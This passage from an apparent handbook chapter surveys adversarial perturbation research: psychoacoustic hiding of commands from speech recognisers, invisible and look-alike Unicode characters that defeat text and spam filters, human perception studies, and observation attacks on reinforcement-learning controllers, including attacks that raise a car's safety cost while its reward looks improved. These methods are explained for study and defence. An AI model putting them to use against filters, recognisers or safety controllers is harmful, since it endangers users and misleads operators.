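An attacker can hide changes to audio behind louder sounds. A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible, both while it lasts and for a moment afterwards, an effect called psychoacoustic masking. MP3 files are small partly because the format uses this effect to discard detail that listeners wouldn't hear.

Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of hearing model in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. They added a perturbation to a recording, kept it below the model's hearing thresholds as far as possible, and made the speech recogniser Kaldi transcribe a command of their choice. The attack worked in up to 98% of cases. In listening tests, nobody could make out the hidden commands, and people understood the original speech as well as before. These results don't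 establish that the recording sounded untouched, and the researchers describe it as "barely distinguishable" from the original.

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) aimed for the stricter claim in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*. Their attack pays a penalty wherever the perturbation is loud enough to hear:

Penalty = average over all frequencies k of max(0, p(k) − θ(k))

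Here p(k) is the perturbation's level at frequency k in a short stretch of sound, and θ(k) is the level below which the original recording masks it. If a loud vowel raises the threshold at some frequency to 40 decibels, a perturbation of 35 decibels adds no penalty. In a pause, where the threshold might be 5 decibels, the same perturbation adds a penalty of 30. The attack therefore moves its changes to where loud speech masks them. It produced the chosen sentence every time, and a study with human listeners supported the claim that the changes were effectively imperceptible.

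A perturbation can have the same norm whether it falls under a vowel or in a pause. The masking threshold is a better guide to whether people can hear it because the threshold depends on the recording, just as the best place to hide a patch depends on the picture.

### Text that looks the same

People see letters on a screen, but a program receives the numbers that stand for them, and different numbers can produce the same letter. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look identical in most fonts but have different codes. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, describe four ways to exploit this:

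- invisible characters, such as a space of zero width
- look-alike letters from other alphabets
- control characters that make text appear in a different order from the one in which it is stored
- control characters that delete a neighbouring character from the display

For example, a spammer could put a zero-width space in the middle of a suspicious word, and the filter may treat it as two meaningless fragments. This works like the old trick of breaking up words with punctuation, except that the reader can't see the change. Boucher and colleagues found that one such change could significantly reduce the performance of vulnerable language systems, and that three could make most of them useless.

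When the original and altered versions of a message produce exactly the same pixels, no test with readers is necessary, because even a perfect observer could only guess which is which. This is the strongest form of imperceptibility in any medium, but it applies only to what is displayed. Searching the message for the suspicious word may still reveal the change, because the computer may fail to find a word that the reader can see.

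Replacing words with synonyms is different because any reader who has both versions can see the change, but the meaning is supposed to stay the same. An attacker might change "a dull film" to "a boring film" and hope that software for sorting reviews no longer classifies the review as negative. Attacks often find replacements using numerical representations that place words from similar contexts close together. Opposites also occur in similar contexts, so an automatic search may suggest replacing "dull" with "exciting", which would reverse the meaning and make the software's changed answer correct.

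Researchers can catch such cases by asking people to label the altered text, judge whether it means the same as the original, and say whether it is grammatical. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested two leading synonym attacks this way in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*. The replacements often failed to preserve the meaning, and 38% introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the attacks' rules to match what people accepted, the success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points.

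### Entries that nobody checks

Anyone who reads an altered cell in a data table can see its new value. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (Ballet, Renard and colleagues, 2019) therefore calls a change imperceptible if it affects only entries an expert would be unlikely to check. For example, a loan officer will look closely at an applicant's income but may not care how long she has had her telephone number.

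They measure this with a weighted norm. Each feature has a weight v for how much attention an expert would pay to it, and the size of a perturbation δ is its norm after each change is multiplied by the feature's weight. Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 and the age of the telephone number 0.1, and both features are scaled from 0 to 1. Changing income by 0.2 then counts as 0.18, while changing the age of the telephone number by 0.8 counts as only 0.08. Under an ordinary norm, the second change would be four times as large as the first.

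Ballet and colleagues based the weights on how strongly each feature correlates with the outcome, not on observations of experts at work. This is the weak point, because it assumes that experts check the most informative features. A loan officer may also check an entry because it is easy to verify or because fraudsters often lie about it. An experiment could test this assumption by giving experts applications, some of them altered, and recording which ones they question.

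People never read most network traffic records, so *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) limits changes using past traffic rather than what an expert would notice. It keeps each altered feature, such as packets per second, within the range already observed for a particular class of traffic. An analyst who looks up one of these values will find nothing unusual about it, but the values may not make sense together.

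## When people are fooled as well

Most tests of classifiers assume that a perturbation won't change how people label an image. If it can mislead people too, their labels are no longer enough to determine whether the classifier has made a mistake.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, warn against defining adversarial examples in a way that assumes people are immune to them. If the definition requires a machine to disagree with people, no input can qualify as adversarial for people, because they can't disagree with themselves. Requiring the change to be imperceptible also rules out such inputs, since anyone who now sees a dog instead of a cat has perceived a change. If an adversarial example is defined as an input that causes a mistake, experiments can show whether people are immune.

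### The crocodile conjecture

Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, argue that people almost certainly have no adversarial examples of the kind that networks have. They altered a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of the brightness range at each pixel, and made the network ResNet-50 answer "baseball", "power drill" or "crocodile" as they chose. For a classifier h, an attack of this kind finds, for an arbitrary image x and any class t that the attacker picks, a perturbation δ with

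‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.01 and h(x + δ) = t

Their "crocodile conjecture" is that no change this small would make a person see the bananas as a crocodile. They reason that people recognise objects largely by shape, and that tiny changes can't alter a shape much. To refute the conjecture, someone would have to show people the altered photograph in the centre of their vision for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, let them choose only between "banana" and "crocodile", and find that they choose "crocodile".

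Blurry photographs, drawings that can be seen as either a duck or a rabbit, and optical illusions all mislead people. Wichmann and Geirhos don't count them as adversarial inputs, because each depends on a particular image, while an attack on a network works on almost any photograph.

Strictly speaking, it is unknown whether people can be fooled by adversarial perturbations in the way networks can. An attacker can't calculate the gradient of a person's judgement, and people's answers vary from one trial to the next. Researchers therefore design perturbations to fool networks and test whether they also affect people. If they don't, the network may just have been a poor stand-in for a person, since perturbations made for one network don't always work even on a similar one.

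### A glimpse of a picture

Elsayed and colleagues designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once. They first added a layer to each network that blurs the image towards its edges, as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 of 255 brightness steps. They showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns to interrupt further processing. People then chose between two answers: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage.

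Any noise can make a picture harder to recognise, so the researchers used two controls. In one, they turned the perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept the amount of noise the same but stopped it from lining up with the picture. People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up. In the cat and dog sessions, for instance, 22 of 35 people were less accurate with the upright perturbation.

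In the other control, the researchers altered a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, towards "cat" or "dog" and offered only those two answers. People chose the targeted animal more than half the time. Poor visibility can't easily explain this preference, because both answers were wrong.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of the effect, from an experiment with the same design and numbers of participants, and probably the same data. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the perturbation than with its upside-down version. Another group, with unlimited time to look at the cats and dogs, still made errors 13.5% of the time with the perturbation and 8.9% with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that the perturbation may have hidden some details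 that people needed.

Wichmann and Geirhos object that people saw the images so briefly that they got only about 75% of the unaltered ones right, when guessing would give 50%, and that the two answer choices were always similar. Their objection is fair. People do respond to something in perturbations made for networks, but confusing cats and dogs slightly more often is a much smaller effect than mistaking a banana for a crocodile.

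### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked 1,800 people, across eight experiments, to guess how a network had labelled strange images. The first experiment used 48 patterns that look meaningless but that AlexNet confidently labelled as familiar things, such as a bagel. People who were shown the network's label and a random alternative chose the network's 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were on the screen, 88% of people matched the network more often than chance would predict.

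The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) explain in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*. It counts people rather than answers. Someone guessing blindly among 48 labels for 48 images would match the network once on average, so anyone with two or more matches was counted as agreeing with it, as were half of those with exactly one. About 26% of blind guessers would get two or more matches and 37% exactly one, so about 45% would be counted as agreeing. The average participant matched the network on about 10% of the images, compared with 2% by chance.

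Dujmović and colleagues then made the alternatives more plausible. For a glowing orange curve that AlexNet had labelled "volcano", people chose between that label and "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such images, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, though the network was more than 99% confident.

People could often see what a pattern had in common with its label, provided the other labels fitted badly. Zhou and Firestone doubt, however, that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda. They also distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier has to choose a label in either case. Their results therefore don't count against the crocodile conjecture, which is about what people take an image to be.

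### Comparing two pictures at leisure

The later experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues used much smaller perturbations, from 2 to 16 brightness steps, and left the pictures on the screen until people answered. In one experiment, 389 people saw two versions of the same photograph, for example one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They were asked to choose the more cat-like version in some rounds and the more truck-like version in others. Their answers changed with the question, which a general preference for the sharper or less noisy version can't explain.

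With a budget of 2 steps, people chose the version that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, while a network not used to make the images did so 85.3% of the time. Over 10,000 choices, a 52% rate would be very unlikely to happen by chance, but one person making a few choices would not notice the bias. The bias grew with the budget. Even at 16 steps, though, people made relatively few errors when they saw one altered picture at a time and had to say what it showed.

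Two steps out of 255 is 0.8% of the brightness range, which is within the limit set by the crocodile conjecture. The experiment therefore refutes the stronger claim that people are unaffected by changes this small. It does not refute the conjecture, because a picture can seem slightly more cat-like than another version of it without anyone mistaking it for a cat.

### Perturbations made with hardened networks

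People's answers changed far more in an experiment reported in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023). The researchers designed perturbations using both ordinary networks and networks hardened by training on altered images. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no burst of patterns afterwards, and then chose among nine kinds of animal with no time limit.

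Perturbations made with an ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. When the perturbations were made with a hardened network and an l-2 budget of 30, people failed to name the original animal about 90% of the time. When the researchers chose a target animal in advance, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. This is probably because a hardened network is unaffected by many faint patterns, so an attack on it has to change features that people use too. Disrupting people's answers as much as a hardened network's still took a perturbation about twice as large.

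A budget of 30 is small compared with the distance between two ordinary photographs of this size, which is typically about 130, and random noise of size 30 hardly affects recognition. But Gaziv and colleagues note that studies of attacks typically use budgets of 3 or less. The budget also far exceeds what the crocodile conjecture allows, which is a change of at most 1% to every value. Since the largest possible distance between two such images is about 388, a 1% change has an l-2 size of 3.9, and a budget of 30 is nearly eight times as large.

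| | Size of change | Viewing time | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed to refute the conjecture | at most 1% per pixel | at least 100–200 ms | Banana or crocodile? | "Crocodile" |
| Elsayed and colleagues | up to 12.5% per pixel | 63–71 ms | Cat or dog? | More errors than with the control |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest budget | up to 0.8% per pixel | unlimited | Which is more cat-like? | 52% chose the favoured version |
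| Gaziv and colleagues | 7.7% per pixel if spread evenly | 200 ms | Which of nine animals? | 60% chose the target |

It is also unclear whether the people in the last experiment were wrong. Perhaps the perturbation had turned a picture of a dog into a picture of a frog, much as Tramèr and colleagues turned some handwritten digits into others. The effect was about the same when people saw the pictures for 800 milliseconds, which suggests that it wasn't just a hasty mistake. The method also worked on random noise, where people named the target 70% of the time. Noise contains no animal to misidentify, so at least in those cases the method had added something new to the image.

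### Brain responses and human-like vision

A perturbation can also change brain activity without any sign that the picture looks different. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects, in three macaques. They fitted a hardened network to the responses of about ten recording sites at a time, used it overnight to design perturbations, and showed the macaques the altered photographs the next day. One site responded to ordinary photographs with 54 to 294 electrical spikes a second, and to the altered versions with an average of 514.

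The perturbations were nearly invisible. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot, so the experiment can't show whether the pictures looked different to them. The researchers suggest that many patterns of activity in this region may correspond to the same perception. If so, even a large change in the brain's response would not necessarily cause a mistake.

Measured brain responses are better evidence than predicted ones. In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes in Robustified, But Not Standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) attacked models that predict people's brain scans from the images they view. Imperceptible changes to the images sharply altered the predictions, but a perturbation designed for one standard model often failed on the others, so its effect may reflect a weakness in that model rather than anything about the brain. Perturbations designed for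 models hardened against such attacks carried over to other models better, but nobody has yet measured people's brain responses to them.

Hardened networks can succeed in these studies and still classify images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a November 2026 paper, describes a test using 1,008 pictures made with an image generator. Two hardened classifiers disagreed on each picture, one answering "lion" and the other "race car", for instance. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels, with no time limit. A person's answer matched the majority answer of the other participants about 86% of the time. The four classifiers, each tested on the pictures designed around it, matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time.

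Those four figures had to average 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with whichever label a person chooses. A classifier that labeled pictures as people do could still have scored far above the rest, but none did. The results are easier to interpret for 17 other hardened classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. These classifiers agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

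Hardening a network keeps its answers stable when real photographs are changed by up to a set amount, and these pictures lay outside that range. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) describe another limit. They searched for images that differed greatly from a starting image at one stage of a network's processing but hardly changed its response. When the images were made using a hardened network, people found them harder to recognise if the difference was at a deeper stage.

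The November paper's comparison of people with classifiers isn't quite fair, because the pictures targeted the weaknesses of particular classifiers, and nobody can yet target a particular person's in the same way. People may therefore have weaknesses that no experiment has found. Still, a classifier's high robustness score is no reason to let it decide what an ambiguous picture shows.

### A misread road sign

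Suppose someone adds marks to a sign that shows a speed limit of 30. A driver who glances at it for a fifth of a second reads 80, as does the car's camera, but a pedestrian who stops to look reads 30. Whether the camera has made a mistake depends on who or what determines the correct answer.

If the hurried driver's reading counts as correct, then a camera that makes the same mistake is right, and there is no adversarial input. An attack would then stop counting as one as soon as it fooled people too, which makes this a poor standard for safety.

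If a careful pedestrian's reading of a marked road sign counts as correct, a camera and a hurried driver who both read it differently are wrong. Elsayed and colleagues use this standard when they say that they fooled people, since their perturbations generally didn't change the answers of people with unlimited time. But if the marks mislead the pedestrian too, the camera's misreading counts as correct under this standard. Elsayed and colleagues add that researchers who want to fool unhurried people will need a better source of truth than human labels.

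The third possible standard is the fact about the world, here the speed limit in force on that road, which remains 30 whatever anyone reads. To use this standard, we must decide which fact the classifier should report. If a vandal repaints the 3 as a perfect 8, a camera that reads 80 has read the sign correctly but has the speed limit wrong. Some images also don't show a real object, such as those in which Gaziv and colleagues drew animals into random noise.

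| Case | Hurried observer | Careful observer | Fact about the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marks mislead people only at a glance | camera right | camera wrong | camera wrong |
| The marks mislead people however long they look | camera right | camera right | camera wrong |
| The sign exists only in a computer-made image | camera right if it matches a first glance | camera right if it matches a long look | no answer |

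When answers are judged by the facts, a machine can also be right when people are wrong. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which networks trained only on adversarial images classified new, natural images well. Some patterns that people overlook must therefore carry information about what an object is. Suppose a classifier calls a mushroom poisonous because of a texture too fine for the eye to see. If the mushroom is poisonous, the people who called it edible were wrong, however carefully they looked.

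For a machine that acts on what it sees, the best ground truth for the error-region definition is the fact itself, and a careful person's label is usually good evidence of it. The handbook's definition is consistent with this because it doesn't require people to see the input correctly. The marked sign is an adversarial input if it makes the car do 80 in a 30 zone, even if the driver who should have corrected the car misread the sign too.

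## Perturbed observations in systems that act step by step

When a self-driving car misreads a sign, it changes its speed, which changes what its camera records next, whereas a classifier's mistake about one image has no effect on the next image. An attacker can alter one observation after another as the car drives, and the damage may come long after the first altered observation.

### The state-adversarial decision process

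Researchers usually describe such systems with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). "Markov" means this probability depends only on the current state and action. The system also receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. The system's policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state. In reinforcement learning, a program finds a good policy by trial and error.

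The value of a state is the total reward that the system can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward of 10 at the second step counts as 9.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, added an adversary to this model. At each step the adversary replaces the state s with a false reading ν(s), chosen from a set B(s) of permitted readings, such as all positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error. The system acts on the false reading, but the world moves on from the true state:

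a is drawn from π(· | ν(s)), then s′ is drawn from p(· | s, a)

For example, a robot moves along a corridor with positions 1 to 4, with its charger at position 3 and the edge of a staircase at position 4. The robot moves right when its sensor reads 1 or 2, plugs itself in when the sensor reads 3, and moves left when it reads 4. Charging earns 10 points, falling loses 10, and either ends the run. The attacker can shift each reading by at most one position.

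If the robot starts at position 2 and nobody interferes, it moves right and plugs itself in, for a value of 9. With the attacker present, this happens instead:

| Step | True position | Reading | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | move right | robot reaches position 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | move right | robot falls down the stairs |

At the second step, the robot takes the correct action for position 2, but it is at position 3, so it moves to 4. The value is now −9, although the attacker changed only one reading and the policy responded correctly to both readings.

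### The best attack is a decision problem too

An attacker who tried to make every action wrong would do less damage. A reading of 3 at position 2 makes the robot try to plug itself into a bare wall. The attacker could keep it there forever, but the robot would then score 0 instead of −9. A more damaging attack leaves the first reading unchanged so that the robot moves within reach of the stairs.

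Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the best attack on a fixed policy is an ordinary Markov decision process. The states are the same, the attacker's "actions" are the readings in B(s), and the attacker's reward is the system's reward with the sign reversed. The policy becomes part of the attacker's environment, so a false reading ŝ leads from s to s′ with probability

p̂(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) · p(s′ | s, a)

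Standard theory then guarantees that a best attack exists and doesn't need to be random. An attacker can also search for it with the same algorithms that train the systems under attack. Zhang, Chen and colleagues did this with simulated walking robots in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). Their adversary learned by interacting with the robot and needed no access to its gradients. It made the robots run backwards and lose points, whereas an earlier strong attack had brought them to a halt with less than a tenth of their usual reward.

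The 2021 paper also shows that this weakness doesn't require a neural network. The researchers computed an exact optimal policy for a small grid with a target and some traps, and stored it as a lookup table. An adversary that could shift the reported position by one cell made the agent run into a trap repeatedly, because the policy was optimal only when the reported position was correct.

### Why there may be no best policy

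An ordinary Markov decision process always has a policy that is at least as good as any other from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues proved that there may be no such policy when an adversary controls the readings, at least among policies that use only the current reading.

The three states in the example are like rooms. In each room, the system can stay or move on to the next, and room 3 leads back to room 1. It earns a point whenever it leaves room 1 or stays in room 2 or 3. The discount factor is 0.99, so a point at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total. The attacker can report any room to the system, whichever room it is actually in.

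| Policy | Start in room 1 | Start in room 2 | Start in room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave room 1, stay in 2 and 3 (no attacker) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same policy, with the attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin, with the attacker | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay, with the attacker | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on, with the attacker | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The attacker ruins the normal policy by reporting room 2 when the system is in room 1, and room 1 when it is anywhere else. The last three policies ignore the readings, so false readings can't affect them.

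Always staying gives the highest possible score from rooms 2 and 3 but nothing from room 1. To improve the score from room 1, a policy would sometimes have to leave when the reading is "room 1". The attacker would then report room 1 in the other rooms, and the scores there would fall. Therefore, no policy of this kind is best from all three rooms.

This matters less if an engineer knows where the system is likely to start. If the robot is equally likely to start in each room, always staying averages 66.7 points and tossing a coin averages 50. Agents whose networks could remember earlier observations were also more robust in the 2021 experiments. With memory, the corridor robot might discount a reading of 2 just after it had moved right from 2. But the attacker could report 1 and then 2, which would look like normal movement and still send the robot down the stairs.

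### From wrong labels to lost reward

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong. With a system that acts, researchers usually measure how much reward the attack costs it:

Loss = V(s) without the attack − V(s) with the attack

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) were the first to test adversarial examples on trained agents in this way. They applied the fast gradient sign method to the screen images of four Atari games. A game frame has no correct label, so they treated the policy's highest-rated action as the correct one, which assumes that the policy plays well.

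The attack often cut the score by half or more with an l-infinity budget of 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. That budget is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame as an 8-bit file would erase the change. The attacker would have to alter the numbers just before they reached the policy. Under another norm, which allowed large changes to a few pixels, the best perturbation in Pong was a fake ball below the real one.

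In Zhang and colleagues' 2020 tests, an attack with a budget of 1/255 lowered a Pong agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst. They also attacked Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, which averaged 3,168 points normally, 2,915 with random noise in its readings and 734 under their strongest attack.

The handbook's definition requires the system to fail, but an agent can lose a little reward or a lot, so someone has to decide how large a loss counts as failure. A Pong agent that wins 21–5 instead of 21–0 has lost reward, but few people would call that a failure.

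The number of wrong actions does not reliably predict the loss. In the corridor, if there is no further interference, the worst action at position 2 reduces the value from 9 to 7.3, because the robot wastes time and then recovers. The worst action at position 3 reduces it from 10 to −10.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this gap between the best and worst action to decide when to attack. In Pong, altering at most a quarter of the frames cut an undefended agent's score to −20.8. Where the paddle goes hardly matters while the ball is far away, so the attack can skip those frames. Timing mattered less in Freeway, a road-crossing game in which the agent normally scored 34.1. Its score fell to 19.6 when the attack was limited to a quarter of the frames, and to 1.2 when every frame was open to attack.

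They also counted how many of a defended agent's actions changed in Freeway. Rotating the picture by one degree changed 26.9% of the agent's actions, and it scored 27.2 points. One version of their own attack changed fewer actions (22.8%), but the agent scored only 21.8 points.

### Safety as a separate quantity

A delivery robot that arrives late has lost reward, and one that knocks somebody over on the way may arrive early. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, therefore measure safety separately. At each step, the system can incur a cost for breaking a safety rule as well as earning a reward. Its task is to

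maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ κ

where κ is the highest cost that its designers will accept. Suppose κ is 5 and a car can drive in three ways:

| Driving style | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 80 | 0 |
| At the speed limit | 100 | 0 |
| Above the speed limit | 130 | 40 |

The best safe policy is to drive at the limit. Liu and colleagues call any policy that earns more reward than this "tempting". Every tempting policy must be unsafe, because otherwise driving at the limit would not be the best safe policy.

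They propose two attackers. The maximum-cost attacker picks the false readings that lead to the highest expected cost. The maximum-reward attacker picks those that lead to the highest expected reward. This is harmful because a car that already follows the best safe policy can get more reward only by breaking the rule. If its speedometer reads low, for example, the car speeds up and arrives sooner. An operator who watches only the reward will think the car's performance has improved.

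The argument holds only if the policy is already the best safe one and the attacker can raise the reward using the permitted readings. A badly trained car might get a higher reward simply by driving better.

Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage from a single false reading:

Increase in expected cost ≤ 2Lε(p·C + γC/(1 − γ))

Here ε is the budget and C the highest cost of one step. L measures how sharply the policy reacts to its readings, and p is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state at the next step. Suppose that L is 2 and ε is 0.05, so a false reading can shift at most 10% of the policy's probability from some actions to others. If C is 1 and γ is 0.99, then:

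- with p = 0, the limit is 0.2 × (0 + 99) = 19.8
- with p = 1, the limit is 0.2 × (1 + 99) = 20

Halving either L or ε halves the limit. Liu and colleagues also use the formula to argue for keeping a safe distance from unsafe states. This is good advice, but distance barely affects the limit here, because the term γC/(1 − γ) allows for a violation at every later step. Liu and colleagues give a second formula for attacks that last a whole run. With p = 0 and the other numbers unchanged, it gives a limit of more than 80,000, although the total cost can never exceed 100. The formulas show which quantities matter, but they may be of little use for judging how safe a particular system is.

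In the experiments, simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" had two kinds of task. In Run, they had to move fast between two boundaries without exceeding a speed limit. In Circle, they earned points for following a large circle but had to stay inside a smaller zone. The table gives average results for the maximum-reward attack on agents with no special defence.

| Task | Reward before | Reward under attack | Cost before | Cost under attack |
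|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 625 | 0.2 | 184 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 359 | 0 | 79 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 714 | 1.3 | 121 |
| Car-Circle | 447 | 296 | 1.3 | 89 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 122 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 232 | 4.5 | 81 |

The attack made all six agents less safe, and four of them earned more reward than before. In Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the reward fell sharply, so an operator monitoring it would have noticed a problem.

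In Ant-Run, the maximum-reward attack produced a cost of 121, nearly twice the 66 produced by the maximum-cost attack. An exact maximum-cost attack would always produce at least as much cost as the maximum-reward attack, but the attacks in the experiments are approximations that choose each false reading as if all later readings will be true.

An older attack, designed to change the agent's actions as much as possible, reduced the reward but barely raised the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that the attack kept the agents away from risky areas. An agent can therefore lose reward but look safe under one attack, and still be vulnerable to another that targets safety.

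### Attacking a controller from recordings

To choose their false readings, Liu and colleagues' attackers use the victim's own estimates of future reward and cost, which an outsider would rarely have. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, needed only 20 recordings of the controller working safely, plus practice in a similar environment. From these they trained three models:

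- a score that separates the situations in the safe recordings from those that a learner gets into
- a stand-in for the controller's policy
- a predictor of the next observation after a given action

At each step, the attack searches for a small change to the reading that would make the stand-in choose an action whose predicted result scores highly. It then passes the altered reading to the real controller. This relies on the stand-in and the controller making similar mistakes, much as altered images often fool networks they weren't made for.

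At the largest budgets in the main results, the average cost of a run rose from 0.1 to 257 in CarRun and from 0 to 256 in DroneRun, where a run lasts at most 300 steps. The attack beat random noise in 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget. It also worked with recordings of a different safe controller doing the same job, so keeping one controller's recordings secret may not protect it. In MetaDrive, a driving simulator, the average cost rose from 0.01 to 11.9 while the reward fell only from 256.5 to 246.7.

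Fan and colleagues warn that the total cost of a run can hide how dangerous an attack is. A drone that breaks a rule in 10% of 300 steps has a total cost of 30, but one that breaks it in 30% of its steps and crashes after 50 has a total of only 15. In their DroneCircle task, as the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.20, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264 and the share of runs that ended early rose from 4% to 94%, yet the total cost fell at the larger budgets.

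The choice of rule can also hide danger. In the MetaDrive task, only speeding has a cost, and a collision or leaving the road ends the run. A car that crashed immediately at low speed would therefore get a perfect safety score. For this reason, Fan and colleagues report the cost per step and the share of runs that ended early, as well as the total cost.

In a test with a small wheeled robot on an indoor track, they avoided the problem by counting every step the robot missed after leaving the track as a violation. Their attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs. The robot never left the track in 5 runs with random noise or 20 runs without interference. They altered the numbers that the robot's software computed from its camera image, so the test doesn't show that someone could do the same by placing an object in front of the camera.

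### True observations of a changed world

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list five targets for attacks on such systems: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. The handbook's definition mentions only input features and observations. Although other cases are harder to classify, an attack that alters a command between the controller and the motor is clearly outside this definition, because the controller received a true reading.

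Besides Atari games, Sun and colleagues attacked a simulated car, using a diffusion model to redraw its camera images and change what they showed. Ordinary noise within a norm budget leaves a pedestrian on a crossing visible, but their attack can remove the pedestrian or produce a series of images in which the car seems to have already passed the crossing. In the Atari game Freeway, a well-defended agent scored 28.5 to 30.8 points under attacks with a norm budget, and 21.8 and 10.6 under the two versions of the new attack.

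This fits the state-adversarial model because the pedestrian is still on the road and only the car's observation is false. The set B(s) now contains realistic pictures instead of ones close to the original. A classifier that outputs "no pedestrian" is correct about the altered image, so the car's action has to be judged by the true state, as with the misread road sign.

**Changes to the surroundings.** Wang and Liu (2025), in *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*, changed the environment rather than the observations. In Overcooked, a game in which two characters cook soup, they made at most three changes to the kitchen before play began, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. They measured the size of an attack by the number of changes, not by a norm.

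In one kitchen, agents trained by playing with copies of themselves normally scored 400. They averaged 36 after random changes to the kitchen and 5 after changes chosen to confuse them. A low score alone doesn't prove that the agent was at fault, because an onion in an awkward place might make the job harder for any cook. But agents that Wang and Liu had trained on altered kitchens averaged 279 after random changes, so most of the loss was avoidable. Agents with a defence designed for norm budgets averaged only 48.

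**Opponents.** In *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019), the attacker is another player, who can affect what the victim observes only by acting in the world they share. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained such players against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The trained players won more than 97% of their games by luring KataGo into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

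In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences, including repeated training against new attackers and a different network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three defences, mostly with variations on the same trick.

| Case | Has someone changed the true state? | Is the observation true? | Does the state-adversarial model cover it? |
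|---|---|---|---|
| False position reading | no | no | yes |
| Pedestrian missing from the image | no | no | yes |
| Onion on a counter | yes | yes | no |
| Opponent's move in Go | yes | yes | no |

The handbook's definition covers the onion and the Go move only if changing the world counts as perturbing the observation of it, the same question that arose with the knocked-over stop sign. This broad reading is useful to a safety engineer, who needs to know that three misplaced objects can disable a kitchen robot. But it is too broad for Go, where every move changes what KataGo observes, so a stronger player's good moves would also be adversarial inputs whenever KataGo lost. Asking whether the system lost to an opponent it should have beaten, such as a program that plays Go badly, would help exclude those moves.

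## How a perturbed input leads to a dangerous state

A program that loses a game of Go has failed, but nobody is in danger. Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants define failure and danger separately, and their definitions show how a wrong reading may or may not lead to an accident.

### Errors, failures and hazards

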